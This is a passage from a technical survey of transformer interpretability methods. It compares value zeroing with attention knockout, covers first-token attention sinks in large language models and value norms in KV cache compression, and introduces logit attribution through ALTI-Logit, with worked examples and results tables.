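Dividing by the total makes each position's scores sum to 1, so rollout can combine scores across layers. The residual vectors stay intact, so the scores cover only what attention adds, whatever the correct mixing ratio is. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that deleting the token's whole vector from the layer's input would be less reliable. Doing so would also change the token's key, and therefore the attention weights on every other token.

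Cosine distance ignores a change that only lengthens or shortens the output vector. This seems to matter little in BERT, since Euclidean distance and a rank-based distance gave the same pattern of results. The scores also have no sign. They measure how much a token changed the vector, but not whether it made the model's answer more or less likely.

### Keeping the weights or letting them grow

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) intervene earlier in the attention computation than value zeroing does. Their attention knockout sets the score of a query-key pair to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of a layer. The pair's attention weight becomes exactly zero, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights so they still sum to 1.

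Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to tokens A, B and C. Zeroing A's value leaves the weights of B and C at 0.3 and 0.2, while knocking out A raises them to 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows the head's output when B's transformed value vector is (1, 2), C's is (3, 1), and A's is either short or equal to the weighted average of the other two.

| Intervention on A | Weights of B and C | Output if A's vector is (0.2, 0) | Output if A's vector is (1.8, 1.6) |
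|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 and 0.2 | (1.0, 0.8) | (1.8, 1.6) |
| value zeroing | 0.3 and 0.2 | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.8) |
| knockout | 0.6 and 0.4 | (1.8, 1.6) | (1.8, 1.6) |

When token A's vector is short, value zeroing barely changes the output and knockout nearly doubles it. When A's vector equals the average of B's and C's, value zeroing halves the output, but knockout has no effect because it shifts A's attention weight to B and C, which together contribute the same content.

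Let α be the removed token's weight, v its transformed value vector and v̄ the average of the other tokens' vectors under the rescaled weights. The head's output changes by

- −αv under value zeroing
- α(v̄ − v) under knockout.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two expressions for a model that controls a robot. The change under value zeroing depends only on the token removed, while the change under knockout also depends on what replaces it.

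The difference between value zeroing and attention knockout matters most for a token with a large attention weight and a small value vector, such as BERT's separator or the attention sinks with short value vectors that Fesser and colleagues studied. Zeroing the token's value barely changes the attention output, while knockout multiplies the contributions of all the other tokens by 1/(1 − α), where α is the removed token's attention weight. This factor is 2 when α is 0.5 and 10 when α is 0.9.

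Descriptions of knockout sometimes omit the rescaling of the remaining attention weights. Geva and colleagues say that value zeroing effectively has the same blocking effect as their method, which is true for the blocked link but not for the others. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) describes knockout as leaving all other computation intact. It applies knockout to a learned vector in the first position of Llama 3.1 8B, which receives 20–60% of the attention in some middle layers. Blocking a token with that much attention multiplies the remaining weights by 1.25 to 2.5.

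The right intervention depends on the question. Value zeroing better measures what a token adds to the output. Attention knockout shows how the model behaves when a position cannot attend to the token, including any benefit or harm from redistributing that attention to other tokens.

### Three tests on agreement sentences

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on 4,276 English sentences in which a single word determines the grammatical number of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they masked "do", and BERT had to choose between "do" and "does", which depends on the cue word "pictures". They fine-tuned BERT on half of the sentences and ran all the tests on the other half. BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% after.

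The cue-word test measured how much of the masked position's total score fell on the cue. Value zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other context-mixing methods did in every layer, and it also did best in RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raw attention did worse than random scores. Norms did much better, but including the residual connection and first normalization made the cue look unimportant again. This is good evidence that value zeroing finds the relevant word. But a model could collect the information in one or two layers, so a high score for the cue in *every* layer doesn't necessarily show faithfulness.

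For the probing test, they trained classifiers to tell singular from plural using only the masked position's vector, then correlated the classifiers' performance in each layer with the cue's score across layers. For the blanking test, on which GlobEnc had done no better than random scores, they compared each method's scores after rollout with the effect of blanking out each word. The table gives the rank correlations for the pre-trained BERT, then for the fine-tuned one.

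| Method | Correlation with probing | Correlation with blanking |
|---|---|---|
| attention weights | 0.10, 0.08 | −0.10, −0.07 |
| norms | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.19, 0.14 |
| ALTI | −0.01, −0.12 | 0.17, 0.19 |
| value zeroing | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.26, 0.31 |

The probing correlations are based on only 12 layers, too few to distinguish 0.65 from 0.52. Probing also works better in each successive layer, so any score that tends to rise with depth will correlate with it. Gradient×input scores fall with depth, and their correlations were −0.96 and −0.99. Value zeroing and probing agree more specifically at layers 4 and 9 of the fine-tuned model, where probing improved sharply and value zeroing also gave the cue a higher score.

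When they presented DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues objected that the blanking test can miss words that support the same prediction, like the two mentions of "failure" in the *Solaris* review, because it blanks one word at a time. They also tested value zeroing with rollout on RoBERTa models for sentiment and for inference between sentences. In these tests they removed many words at once, and the method did poorly, though they acknowledge that their setup was different.

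The objection is weaker for the agreement sentences, since Mohebbi and colleagues chose sentences with a single decisive word, but it is a good reason not to assume that the result holds for sentiment. Value zeroing also removes one token at a time, so its results may match those of blanking partly because the two methods share a weakness. The poor result on RoBERTa may come from rollout, which loses information between layers, rather than from the single-layer scores.

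Correlations as low as 0.26 and 0.31 are compatible with a method that reliably finds the cue but ranks the other words badly, because a rank correlation counts every word in the sentence and most words have almost no effect on the verb. In one example, blanking the cue lowered the probability of the correct form by 0.99, which leaves little for the other words to contribute. If a sentence has 11 tokens, a method that always ranks the cue first and puts the other ten in random order will have an average correlation of 3/(11 + 1) = 0.25. The reported values therefore do not justify reading much into the order of the lower-ranked words.

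### Homophones in French speech

In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same. To transcribe "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), a speech recognition system has to get the plural from "les". In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 recordings of this kind, all of which the models transcribed correctly. A spoken word covers about 19 audio frames on average, so they zeroed the value vectors of all its frames together.

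The study compared XLSR models, which use only an encoder to turn audio directly into text, with Whisper models, which have an encoder for the audio and a decoder that writes the text one token at a time. In XLSR, value zeroing showed that the cue contributed to the ambiguous word mainly in the middle layers. In Whisper, the spoken cue contributed little in the encoder, and the decoder drew mostly on the cue it had already written. Norm-based measures gave similar results, while raw attention was nearly uniform.

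Changing the input confirmed this. Silencing the cue in the recording made XLSR much less confident about the ambiguous word but hardly affected Whisper. Replacing the written cue in Whisper's decoder with an unknown-word symbol sharply reduced Whisper's confidence. These results support value zeroing more strongly than the blanking correlations do, because the method predicted a difference between the two kinds of model and between the cue in the recording and the same word in the decoder's text.

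Probing results also agreed for the encoders, with a jump in accuracy around layer 10 of XLSR. Probing was uninformative for Whisper's decoder, where classifiers were already very accurate on a model with random weights. They could probably recognize the written word, whose spelling indicates its grammatical number.

### Several cues for one pronoun

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) studies sentences in which several words carry the same information. For example, a name, "actor" and "he" in a short biography can each be enough to predict a later "his". The study used biographies with two to six such cues and kept those for which the model predicted the right pronoun. Value zeroing showed that BERT relied mainly on the first cues and GPT-2 on the last. Replacing names with pronouns did not change this, so the pattern depends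 on position and not on whether the first cue is a name.

A high value-zeroing score shows that a cue changed the vector at the pronoun's position, but that change might not affect the model's prediction. Amirzadeh and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct pronoun. They made a second version of each biography with every gendered word swapped, so "Ron" became "Amy" and "actor" became "actress". While running the original text, they replaced one token's value vector in one layer with the corresponding vector from the swapped version. A large drop in the correct pronoun's probability means that the prediction depended on the original vector.

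This test, called value patching, mostly agreed with value zeroing. The exception was GPT-2 when the only cues were a first and a last name. In that case, patching the first name mattered more, which makes sense because last names rarely indicate gender.

The result for GPT-2 shows which positions the model reads from, but not where the information at those positions came from. When GPT-2 predicts the pronoun, its vector for a "he" late in the text can already contain information from the name at the start. Zeroing or patching the value vector at "he" removes or replaces that information along with the information from "he" itself.

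### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

Geva and colleagues used knockout to find out when a language model retrieves a fact. They tested a GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts it completed correctly. An example is "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct completion is "Apple". The subject is "Beats Music", and the remaining words express the relation.

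"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocked attention from the last position of a factual prompt to the subject, to the other words, which express the relation, or to the last position itself. Information blocked in one layer might still pass in the next, so the paper blocked attention in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position seems to receive the relation first and the subject afterward.

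The last subject token mattered most. The model usually kept its prediction when this was the only subject token visible to the last position, but the prediction typically lost 50–100% of its probability when only the first or second-to-last subject token was visible. Geva and colleagues also checked whether an attention block's output, converted directly into word scores, ranked the correct answer first. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, but for only 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject.

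The order of events held for windows of 1 to 21 layers, except that blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 had no noticeable effect, possibly because the model can pass this information along in several layers. Wider windows have larger effects, so the 60% drop for the subject is specific to a window of nine layers.

The first position also makes the effect sizes harder to interpret. Blocking it reduced the probability substantially, whichever word was there. When Geva and colleagues left it unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other words shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. When the last position could attend only to the first, attention never ranked the correct answer first. The first token may hold a lot of attention weight without supplying the fact, so that blocking it makes the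 other contributions too large. Geva and colleagues did not test this explanation, but value zeroing would be a simple way to do so.

Models may differ in how they retrieve facts. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2, early feed-forward blocks contribute most to adding facts to the subject's vector. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the entire output of attention or feed-forward blocks and found that in Qwen models, early attention contributes more than feed-forward blocks at the last subject token.

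### Zero is not a neutral value

A trained model almost never processes a value vector of exactly zero or a position that cannot attend to earlier tokens. A large effect from either intervention can therefore mean that the model lost information it needed, or that its later layers received a vector unlike any that occurred in training.

Zheng and colleagues studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions, in simulated household tasks. Its beginning-of-sequence token receives a lot of attention and has a small value vector. They zeroed that vector in every layer, masked the token (as in knockout), or replaced its value vector with the one from a different scene. The second column gives the median change in the robot's planned actions from 15 starting states, and the third gives the number of tasks completed.

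| Intervention | Change in actions | Successes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 107 |
| value zeroing | 0.238 | 140 |
| knockout | 0.036 | 116 |
| value from another scene | 0.003 | 107 |

The token's value is nearly the same in every scene, so replacing it has almost no effect. Zeroing it removes a constant that the rest of the network normally receives, which changes the actions a lot. The token contains almost no information about the scene, but the model's output still depends on it.

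The success rate also rose by 13.2 percentage points with value zeroing, and by 6.0 points in a second experiment. Zheng and colleagues do not know why. The result shows that a token can have a large effect on the output without helping the model.

Knocking out this token changed an attention block's output by 5.67 on average, while zeroing its value changed it by 2.96. One would expect knockout to have the larger effect here because the value vector is small. But zeroing had the larger effect on the model's actions for all 15 starting states. The size of a change within one layer, which the value-zeroing score measures, may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the final output.

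Natural replacement values avoid the problem of an artificial zero, but they change what the test measures, because a value from another input adds its own content and may mislead the model. Zheng and colleagues found that zeroing the values of the first and last action tokens in π0.5's plan left the success rate about the same (+2.8 points), while replacing them with values from another scene lowered it by 3.2 to 7.2 points. The choice of replacement also affects which explanation method looks best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well in tests with natural replacement values did much worse in tests with zeros.

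For knockout, one remedy is to add a control that does similar damage by blocking other links. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks one kind of link in four consecutive layers, then compares this with blocking other kinds in the same layers. If all blocks of similar size do equal damage, we learn little about any particular link. The control is most useful when it removes about as much attention as the original knockout, because the rescaling depends on the amount removed.

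Interventions can also change attention in later layers, because the altered vectors produce new queries and keys. These changes don't always matter. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) removed whole attention heads and got similar results whether the later attention weights could adjust or were held at their original values.

### Redundancy and indirect paths

Removing a single link, like blanking one word at a time, underestimates the link's importance when another link carries the same information. One can remove groups of links instead, but there are usually too many groups to test them all.

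Information can also reach a position indirectly. If the last position cannot attend to "Beats", it may still attend to "Music", whose vector took in information from "Beats" in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues call this leakage. They point out that a link is critical if cutting it damages the prediction despite leakage. But a knockout with no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a token, because the token's information may have leaked through other positions.

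Blocking more layers closes more indirect paths but makes it harder to tell where the information moves. For this reason, *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, leaves indirect paths open and blocks attention from the answer to an object's image tokens one layer at a time. *VLA-Trace* (2026) also includes knockouts across every layer of a robot-control model, to test whether the model needs a source such as the written instruction at all.

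### Cost

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes value zeroing as computationally heavy because it requires many passes through the model. A full table of scores needs one recomputation per token in every layer, so a 500-token text takes about as much work as 500 ordinary passes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues included value zeroing in their comparison of translation methods, but left out many other methods that perturb the input because they would have taken too long.

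Value zeroing takes much less computation when only one position's scores are needed. Because the attention weights stay fixed, one can subtract each token's weighted vector from that position's attention output and run the result through the rest of the layer. Doing this for all tokens takes about as much computation as one extra pass. Rollout, however, requires the scores for every position.

Knockout can require even more computation. Centering a window on each of GPT-2's 48 layers and blocking three groups of positions in turn takes 144 runs per prompt, or about 174,000 for Geva and colleagues' 1,209 prompts. Testing each head separately multiplies the number of runs. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which heads use the image when a model writes each word of a caption. One of their models has 1,024 heads, so a 15-word caption would require 15,360 knockouts.

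They estimate the effects from gradients instead. Let G_j be the gradient of the word's logit, read out at the head's own layer, with respect to the attention weight α_j. Let Ḡ be the average of these gradients, weighted by attention, and let R be the set of blocked tokens. Knocking out R lowers the logit by approximately

Σ_{j∈R} α_j (G_j − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ_{j∈R} α_j).

Subtracting Ḡ and dividing by the remaining weight account for the rescaling. In the example with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, suppose the logit is the first entry of the head's output and A has the short vector. The gradients are then 0.2, 1 and 3, and their weighted average is 1. For token A, the formula gives a drop of 0.5 × (0.2 − 1) / 0.5 = −0.8, so the logit rises from 1.0 to 1.8, as in the table. For value zeroing, the estimate is α_j G_j, which is a drop of 0.1 for A.

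The formula is exact here because the logit depends linearly on the head's output. In a real model it is an approximation and can fail when blocking a head's attention to the image changes the output a lot. Wahba and colleagues therefore checked their selection with actual knockouts in six vision-language models. Blocking the selected heads affected the predicted word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria.

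## The first token in large language models

When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the first position of a prompt, GPT models predicted facts much less well, whichever word was there. In most large language models, this position holds a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which marks the start of a text and stands for no word. Like BERT's separator, it is an attention sink. In Llama 3.1 405B it receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

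The BOS token cannot carry any content from the prompt, because the decoder's mask lets the first position attend only to itself. If every text starts with the same BOS token, its vector at each layer is the same in every text. Each head therefore has one fixed transformed value vector, s, for this token. The token adds αs to the head's output, where only the attention weight α depends on the text.

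### Heads that switch off

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, measured transformed value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B on a short text about summer and winter. On average, the BOS token's vector was much shorter than those of other tokens. In the residual stream, its vector is far longer than the others at nearly every layer. Both can be true because the model normalizes each residual-stream vector before applying the value matrix, so the length of the result depends mainly on that vector's direction, as in BERT.

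To study how this pattern develops, they trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task. Each sequence begins with BOS and continues with characters drawn using letter statistics from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character instead repeats the one before the trigger. The feed-forward block can handle ordinary characters by itself, so the model needs attention only at triggers. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and everywhere else to BOS, which had the shortest value vector.

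Guo and colleagues explain the first token's large attention weight and short value vector as mutually reinforcing. Where attention can only add noise, training moves weight to the token with the shortest value vector. Once that token has most of the weight, its own vector becomes the main source of noise, so training shrinks it further, which leads training to move even more weight to the token. When they replaced softmax with ReLU, which allows weights of zero, the model learned the task without forming an attention sink.

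Their theory also predicts that the sink's best value vector cancels whatever the other tokens still add, apart from a constant that doesn't affect predictions, so it is not exactly zero. If the sink has a weight of 0.9 and the other tokens together add (0.2, 0.1), a sink vector of (−0.22, −0.11) brings the total to about zero. The proof assumes that the other tokens add the same remainder at every position, so a real model could only approximate this.

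Large models behave similarly. One head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends mostly to BOS on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on code. Setting its output to zero made predictions much worse for code but hardly affected them for Wikipedia. This is direct evidence that a head switches off in some contexts, which average norms could not provide for BERT. Guo and colleagues saw similar behavior in many heads and chose this one because it is easy to interpret.

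In one layer of OLMo 7B, attention to the sinks rose quickly to more than 90% across training checkpoints, and the sinks' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is consistent with mutual reinforcement but does not show that either change caused the other.

### Limiting how far information spreads

Barbero and colleagues propose that switching heads off helps by limiting what they call over-mixing. Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging over many layers can make them too similar to be useful. The more weight a head puts on the first token, the less it mixes the others.

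There is a proven upper limit on how much a small change to one input token can affect another token's final vector. Apart from constants, the limit is the sum, over all paths between the two tokens, of the product of the attention weights along each path, much as in rollout. If a model has one head per layer and the sink takes 0.8 of the attention weight everywhere, a path that moves between ordinary tokens three times has a product of at most 0.2³ = 0.008.

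In one experiment with Gemma 7B, changing a single word of a text, for example "greatest" to "best", affected other tokens' vectors much more when the BOS token was removed. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of attention sinks, because removing BOS can damage a model that has always seen it. In the same study's small models, which were trained with BOS always in first position, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

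Their training experiments provide better evidence. The experiments used models of about 120 million parameters, trained on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks hardly formed at a context length of 128 tokens and were much more common at longer lengths, although the final losses were similar. Sinks are also more common in larger models. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 is 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

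Both trends fit the over-mixing account, but they do not rule out a simpler one. A longer context also contains more irrelevant tokens for a head to avoid, and a larger model may have more specialized heads that are rarely needed. The two accounts are compatible because an inactive head does not mix information between tokens.

Attention sinks can form without a BOS token at the first position. In models trained without BOS in a fixed place, sinks still formed at the first token, whatever it was. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also finds first-position sinks in models that have no BOS token. But in Llama and Mistral models, the sink disappears when the whole input is one repeated token.

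### First-token contributions in Llama

In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone compare three measures of the first token's importance, each averaged over layers, heads and positions on educational web text. Their contribution weight is the signed projection of a token's vector onto the layer's output.

| Model | Attention weight | Norm-weighted attention | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
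| Llama 1B | 0.632 | 0.147 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.708 | 0.159 | 0.142 |

In the 8B model, the first token's contribution weight is a fifth of its attention weight. Most of this drop comes from the token's short value vector. Adding direction lowers the figure slightly in the 8B model but raises it in the 1B model, although Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe direction as reducing it further. Contribution weights sum to 1 across all heads, while attention weights sum to 1 within each head, so the two are not shares of the same total.

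A head that gives 0.95 of its weight to BOS may get most of its small output from BOS, yet barely affect the layer's output, because other heads produce much longer vectors. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, recorded which token in each head had the largest product of attention weight and value norm. The first token had the largest product more often than any other token in about 51% of the heads in Gemma 7B and 60% of those in Llama 3.2 1B. So the first token is not always a minor contributor within its head, even when its value vector is short.

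The first token also makes attention look more selective than it is. In the 8B model, the average entropy of the attention weights (a measure of how spread out they are) is 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. These values correspond to an even spread over about 3 and 14 tokens.

### A vector that opposes the others

Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. The other tokens' value vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another, so they share a weak common direction. Mudarisov and colleagues independently found the same pattern in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, with typical cosines of −0.1 to −0.2 between the first token's value vector and the others. The first token's value vector was 0.05 to 0.30 times the usual length.

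Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether the small vector matters by gradually shrinking it to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector became shorter. The model therefore uses the vector, so the first token is not an empty placeholder in this model.

However, the experiment does not show that the model depends on the opposition, because scaling the vector removes its component against the other tokens along with its component in every other direction. Later layers may instead depend on the constant that BOS normally adds, as in the robot-control model, where zeroing a nearly constant value changed the planned actions. Removing only the opposing component would be a better test.

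### How the sink affects a head's output length

Suppose a head gives weight α to the first token. Let w be the average of the other tokens' transformed value vectors, using their weights rescaled to sum to 1. The head's output is then

o = αs + (1 − α)w.

Taking the dot product of o with itself gives the squared length

‖o‖² = α²‖s‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

where κ = ‖w‖ and γ is the dot product of s and w. The middle term is negative when the sink opposes the other tokens.

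This is exact for one position. To model a whole head, Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat κ and γ as constants, an approximation that fits well in most layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They describe κ as the average length of the other value vectors, but the derivation requires the length of the average vector, which is shorter when the vectors point in different directions.

To find the weight that makes the output shortest, we set the derivative with respect to α to zero:

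α‖s‖² + (1 − 2α)γ − (1 − α)κ² = 0

α_min = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + ‖s‖²).

With κ = 1, ‖s‖ = 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2, γ is −0.04 and the output is shortest when the sink's weight is 1.04 / 1.12, or about 0.93. Increasing the weight beyond this point makes the output longer. The table compares this case with a sink vector of the same length perpendicular to w, and with a zero vector.

| Weight on the first token | Output length, opposing sink | Perpendicular sink | Zero vector |
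|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.305 | 0.331 | 0.300 |
| 0.93 | 0.185 | 0.199 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |

Cunningham and Muça Cirone see the minimum below 1 as evidence that the sink actively suppresses information, but support for this is limited. The output is only 7% shorter at the minimum than at a weight of 1. A perpendicular sink also has its minimum below 1, at about 0.96, so the minimum alone does not indicate opposition. Above a weight of two thirds, a zero vector would shorten the output more than the opposing vector does.

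The opposing vector has a larger effect on the output's direction. At a weight of 0.93, the other tokens contribute 0.07 along their average direction, and the sink subtracts about 0.037 from that. At 0.96 these contributions cancel, leaving only the sink's perpendicular component, so the head adds nearly the same vector whatever the text contains.

This fits Cunningham and Muça Cirone's explanation for the opposition. A head gives many irrelevant tokens small weights, and because their value vectors share a direction, these small contributions add up. The sink could cancel their sum. In one head they plotted, short outputs lay outside the range of directions typical of ordinary value vectors, but moved inside it when the sink's vector was set to zero. This is limited evidence, because without the sink's vector the output is only a weighted sum of ordinary value vectors.

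### Passive or active?

The survey by Su and colleagues treats short value vectors as key evidence that sinks let heads do nothing. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) gives this reading some support. In several models that process images and text, certain image tokens become sinks with short value vectors that point in much the same direction as the text sink's. These tokens receive 29–77% of the attention within the image but supply only 3–16% of the output's length. Removing their contribution barely changes the output's direction (a cosine of at least 0.98 with the original). The text sink stays in place, however, so this does not test whether a model can work without any sink vectors.

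The same paper describes an exception in some layers of Gemma 4, which attend only to a limited window of tokens and cannot reach the text sink. In these layers, the image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and removing them changes the output's direction a lot, with cosines of 0.02 to 0.67.

In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues studied, a short-vector sink's vector could be replaced with another sink's vector or a zero vector with little harm, but not with an ordinary token's vector. The replacement only had to be short. In Llama, perplexity rose, and the difference may be due to the models themselves or to small effects adding up when 29 layers are changed at once.

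*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) supports a reading between the two. In models that handle several kinds of input, the sink's value vectors are small but structured, and rotating the heads' outputs toward these vectors, with the outputs' length unchanged, improved performance. This suggests that the sink supplies a useful bias, a constant that the head can add in varying amounts. Such a bias could also subtract a common direction from the other tokens, as Guo and colleagues' theory predicts in their toy task.

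On present evidence, the bias interpretation explains the most. It accounts for the small contribution, the fixed vector and the harm from removing it, without assuming that the vector's main purpose is opposition. It is also consistent with some heads being nearly inactive. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some sink heads may be expendable even though removing BOS can severely damage the model. Both can be true because removing a dormant head deletes only a small vector, while removing BOS forces every dormant head to attend to other tokens.

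Sinks at later positions may work differently, since they can receive information from earlier tokens. *Attention Sinks* (2025) accepts the earlier explanations for the first token and finds that later sinks can mark groups of tokens with a shared vector that remains detectable in deeper layers.

### Value norms in cache compression

A decoder's cache of earlier keys and values takes up a lot of memory for long texts. Compression methods delete the entries that seem least important, so they offer a practical test of importance scores. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, took two methods that rank tokens by past attention, H2O and Scissorhands, and multiplied each token's score by the ℓ1 norm of its value vector (the sum of its entries' absolute values).

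The table gives each version's plain average score across 16 long-text tasks, with a cache half the length of the prompt.

| Model and method | Full cache | Attention only | Attention times value norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, H2O | 32.7 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, Scissorhands | 32.7 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| Vicuna 7B, H2O | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, Scissorhands | 31.8 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

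Including the norm improved results on 12 to 14 of the 16 tasks in each comparison and recovered between half and three quarters of the average performance lost by halving the cache. The absolute gains were modest because that loss was small. The extra calculation hardly affected speed.

Without an exception for the first tokens, the method could delete them because their value vectors are so short. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe therefore always keep the first 20 tokens in Llama and the first 40 in Vicuna. Deleting the sink would pass all of its weight to the other tokens. In the output-length model's example with a weight of 0.93, this would increase the output's length from 0.185 to 1.

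Newer methods mostly keep the value norm but change how they estimate attention or measure damage. *Expected Attention* (2025) predicts how much attention future tokens will pay to each entry and multiplies this by the length of the transformed value vector. *CriticalKV* (2025) adds transformed value norms to three existing methods and cuts their average compression loss by more than half across three models and 29 datasets.

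*KVCompose* (2025) reports that value norms varied by a factor of up to about 100, but its method leaves them out because scoring tokens by attention alone proved reliable enough. Whether the norm helps therefore depends on the rest of the method.

The usefulness of value norms also depends on the task. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* combines value norms with an estimate of future attention based on each key's direction. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, removing the value norm lowered the score to 58.2, while using only the norm gave 76.0. The table shows results on two RULER tasks for Qwen3-8B after the method deleted 70% of the cache.

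| Score used | single_3 | CWE |
|---|---|---|
| value norm only | 71.2 | 82.0 |
| key direction only | 0.4 | 92.6 |
| both | 73.2 | 95.1 |

*DropKV* (2026) replaces the norm with the distance between a token's value vector and the head's output. Deleting a token has the same effect as attention knockout. For a given attention weight, the change in the output is proportional to this distance, so a token with a long value vector is safe to delete if that vector is close to the output. DropKV beat CriticalKV by 3.3 to 7.3 points on RULER in three models, using texts of 128,000 tokens and keeping 5% of the cache. The methods also differ in how they weight attention and select tokens, so the gain may not come from the distance alone.

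## Tracing a language model's next-token prediction to its input tokens

A value norm or a contribution weight measures what a token adds to a single head or layer. To explain why a language model predicted "Paris", we have to follow these additions through every layer to the logit for "Paris". Part of this is easier in current decoders than in BERT, and part is harder.

### Logits as sums, and gated feed-forward blocks

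Because most decoders normalize before each block, the final vector at the last position is simply the last token's embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks there. The model computes a word's logit as the dot product of this vector and the word's output vector u_w, so the logit is also a sum:

logit_w = x · u_w + Σ_l a_l · u_w + Σ_l m_l · u_w

Here x is the embedding, and a_l and m_l are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer l. Another normalization comes before the dot product, but if its scale is fixed, it only changes u_w in a known way.

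Splitting the attention terms by position works as in BERT. The feed-forward terms are harder, because many newer models use gated blocks:

FFN(x) = (σ(x W_G) ⊙ x W_U) W_D

The function σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each neuron's output is the product of a gate, σ(x W_G), and a content value, x W_U. Suppose token A contributes 2 to a neuron's gate input and nothing to its content, while token B contributes 3 to the content and nothing to the gate input. The gate is σ(2) = 1.76, and the output is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Removing either token would make the output zero.

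A method that holds the gate fixed gives all 5.28 to B. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch and colleagues instead send credit back through both branches, with equal weight by default, so each token gets 2.64, which is also its Shapley value in this example. But the equal weights are a choice that the model's output does not determine.

### ALTI-Logit

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, a three-step method that combines the sum of logit terms with ALTI's scores.

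1. For each layer and position, it takes the dot product of u_w with the vector that the position adds through attention. The result is the amount by which that position raises or lowers the word's logit in that layer.
2. It divides this amount among the input tokens, since the vector at each position already mixes several of them. The shares come from ALTI's distance-based scores, multiplied over the earlier layers by rollout.
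3. It adds up each token's credit over all layers.

In the paper's example, one position adds 10 to a logit and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its share of the logit is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

ALTI's shares are never negative, so the sign of a token's credit comes from the position, not the token. If "upon" had lowered the predicted word's score within a vector that raised it overall, "upon" would still have received positive credit.

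ALTI-Logit keeps the feed-forward outputs as separate terms and, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, does not trace them back to tokens. Apart from biases, the logit is the sum of the token scores and these terms, so the token scores alone do not account for all of it. This matters because feed-forward blocks help with the kind of grammar that ALTI-Logit was tested on. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found single neurons in GPT-2 that favor singular nouns after "this" or "that".

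### Contrasting grammatical choices

In the tests, the methods explained the difference between a model's logits for two words, such as the higher logit for "has" than for "have" after "A report about the Impressionists". A grammatical rule identifies the evidence, here "report". A method's score is the average of 1 divided by the rank it gives the highest-ranked evidence token. The score is 1 if that token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

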